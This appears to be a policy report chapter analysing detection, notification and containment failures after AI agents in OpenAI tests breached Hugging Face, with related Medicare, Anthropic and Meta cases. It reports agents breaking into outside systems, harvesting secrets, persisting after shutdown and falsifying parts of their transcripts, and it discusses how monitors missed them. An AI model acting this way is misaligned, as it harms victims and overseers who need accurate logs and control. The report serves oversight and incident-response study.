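Hugging Face responded without knowing who was attacking it. Its staff closed the entry points, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. According to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure because they couldn't distinguish leftover test code from malicious software. These measures were appropriate whoever the attacker was, which is what the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted from their first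 measures.

When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands. Few emergency plans would have anticipated this obstacle. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to running an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware to do this. Developers could help by giving verified emergency responders access in advance, and the duty officer in the handoff specification should know whom to ask for it.

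### Two companies with the same incident

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and published its notice, which said that an autonomous agent was responsible but that the model was unknown. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on its systems. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure, and at first nobody saw a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating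 the same incident.

Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. It is unclear when, so an earlier match may not have been possible. Still, the two companies were in contact for three days before they compared the evidence that connected them. A public notice can warn everyone to change their passwords, but it is a poor way to find the source of an attack because the identifying details are usually too sensitive to publish. The two-part alert proposed earlier would have suited this case, because Hugging Face could have sent a restricted list of server names and accounts to every company that tests agents of this kind and asked each to check its own logs.

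OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

### Stopping the agents

OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. A good deal of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened during those hours, even though the response was fast compared with reporting rules that allow days.

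The wider shutdown took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July, its staff reported having shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the particular model and any derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too. The scenario in the stand-down test proposed in the previous section, in which one copy of an agent is still active after the all-clear, is therefore plausible.

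Notification was uneven. Agents had also used accounts on four outside services, and on 28 July, 15 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI wrote that it would notify the services' owners. It is also uncertain how much the US government knew. Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement, but Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI had heard, and the FBI declined to comment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Those steps may establish responsibility, but they came much too late to help with containment.

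OpenAI also delayed some large training runs and the release of its next model, Astra. It then wrote new rules for its staff. Software that monitors the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a possible danger, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. These rules cover several of the recipient's duties in the handoff specification, including a deadline and a default.

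According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim with hindsight, and it improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation using examples of the same behaviour, so the system may do less well on the next unfamiliar case. An alert alone would not have been enough, as the one on 27 June showed, so the requirement to pause unless staff can rule out the danger is probably the more valuable change.

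### The Medicare portal and other breaches

The delay in the Australian case was much longer, and far fewer details are public. An AI system reportedly accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government reportedly received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

Those two dates do not show whether detection or reporting failed. If the developer discovered the access on 9 September, detection failed, because the developer notified the government almost immediately. If it knew on 19 June, it waited 83 days to notify the government. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would address only the second case. In either case, the government was both the victim and the authority best placed to respond, so it could neither protect itself nor respond during those 84 days unless it had found the access itself.

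Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. If the first breach was in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. The timing suggests that the news about OpenAI prompted other developers to search their own records, or at least to publish what they found. If so, one victim's disclosure served as an early warning for the industry.

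The table leaves unknown dates blank.

| Incident | Access began | Developer noticed | Developer or others told the victim | Public disclosure | Access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July, after the victim had found the attack itself | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (reported) | | 10 September (reported) | | 84 days |
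| Anthropic's three breaches | April at the earliest | | | 30 July | |
| Meta | | | | By 26 August | |

The nine days for Hugging Face and the 84 for Medicare are not a fair comparison of two developers' honesty, because Hugging Face helped to trace the intrusion, which an unaware victim could not have done. The company found the intrusion itself, had the expertise to analyse it and published a notice within days. Its credentials then turned up in OpenAI's investigation, which allowed the two companies to confirm the link within a day.

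### Which step failed

The same incident can include several kinds of failure, and each needs a different remedy.

| Episode | Main failure | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Message board seen in late May | Notification, because the warning did not reach the leaders who later needed it | One internal register of odd agent behaviour, which responders must check |
| Alert of 27 June | Action, because staff let the run continue | A pause by default |
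| Restart on 7 July | Action, because the repair left the agents' behaviour unchanged | Independent approval before tests resume |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Detection, because nobody combined the signals over the weekend | Automatic correlation of alerts and a responder on call |
| First contact on 17 July | Notification, because neither company shared the identifying evidence | A restricted alert to companies that test such agents |
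| Medicare portal | Detection or notification | A published date of discovery |

Two of the three failures at OpenAI before the attack were failures to act, which better detectors would not have prevented. Legal reporting duties would not have helped much either, because they generally apply after a serious incident, and before 11 July OpenAI could regard the trouble as an internal security problem.

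The agents were still working their way into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, and they did not download its private source code until the early hours of Monday. If a faster alert had led someone to cut network access on Saturday evening, the company would probably have kept that code private.

### When international bodies entered

The two companies contained the attack without help from an international body. The OECD was probably the first international organisation to record it. Its incident monitor had an entry by 20 July, four days after the victim's notice and one day before OpenAI's admission. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because an AI agent had directly harmed property. Software wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. Such an entry is useful to researchers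 but does not alert anyone in particular.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the breach in September, at least 50 days after the attack ended. The panel found failures in both monitoring and response. The companies' own accounts support both findings, since Hugging Face's tools had produced signals that nobody combined and OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious test continue.

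The panel has no right to see a developer's logs, so it depended largely on what others were willing to disclose. OpenAI's and METR's full reports appeared only on 26 August. The panel's role was to review decisions that had already been made.

Earlier international involvement would have been most useful between 16 and 20 July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agent had been Chinese. A trusted intermediary could have asked developers in several countries to search their logs for traces of the attack, without first accusing any of them. The planned US-China channel did not exist in July, but it might one day carry such a request between the two governments.

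### What public transcripts can reveal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory, described at the beginning, looks for incidents from outside the companies by collecting public transcripts. Its staff found about one credible incident for every 260 transcripts, so most of their work is discarding material.

The Observatory could not have found the Hugging Face attack. Its count ended in March, before the first known message on OpenAI's message board in May. The attack also came from internal tests, so there were no ordinary users to post what they saw. The evidence outside OpenAI was on the servers of Hugging Face and a few other companies.

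The Observatory's figures are more useful as a general warning. The sharp rise in its monthly count gave readers in the spring some reason to expect more trouble from AI agents, but they could not tell from it which developer's agents to watch.

Posted conversations are also hard to verify. They may leave out earlier instructions, and users can edit or invent them entirely. The Observatory's staff can judge whether a transcript is credible, but they would usually need the developer's logs to confirm what the system did. A count of cases also doesn't show whether any developer investigated a case or changed a model as a result. If the Observatory sent each serious case to the developer concerned and published the reply, or noted that none came, its data would provide some information about response as well as detection.

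### Limits of the evidence

The table has only four entries, three of them incomplete, so it can't show how often each step fails. The Hugging Face attack makes up much of the record partly because it is the best documented. It may also be unusual, because few victims could run a large AI model on their own servers to reconstruct an attack, as Hugging Face did.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. OpenAI chose what to publish about its own mistakes, although it included the unflattering decision of 27 June. The independent investigation was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so they did not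 check the account of who had seen which warning.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, though they state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

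According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably fix the root causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish the basic facts. These initial inquiries matter more for the emergency response, while the decision to restart a model depends more on the full investigation.

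The logs may be incomplete or wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. OpenAI calls the attack a warning shot, and one of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that might be the last. Getting another warning depends partly on future agents leaving records that people can trust.

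Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. The recorded delays are also likely to be too short on average, because an intrusion that has gone undetected for a year does not yet appear in any table. If victims and developers searched independently, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose that victims found 20 incidents in a year, developers found 30, and 6 were on both lists. Developers would then have found 6 of the victims' 20, or 30%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total would be about

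30 / 0.30 = 100

Together the two groups would have found 44 incidents (20 + 30 − 6), leaving about 56 that nobody had noticed. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous attacks are easier for both groups to find, which increases the overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Using it for AI incidents would require two lists that someone outside the companies could compare.
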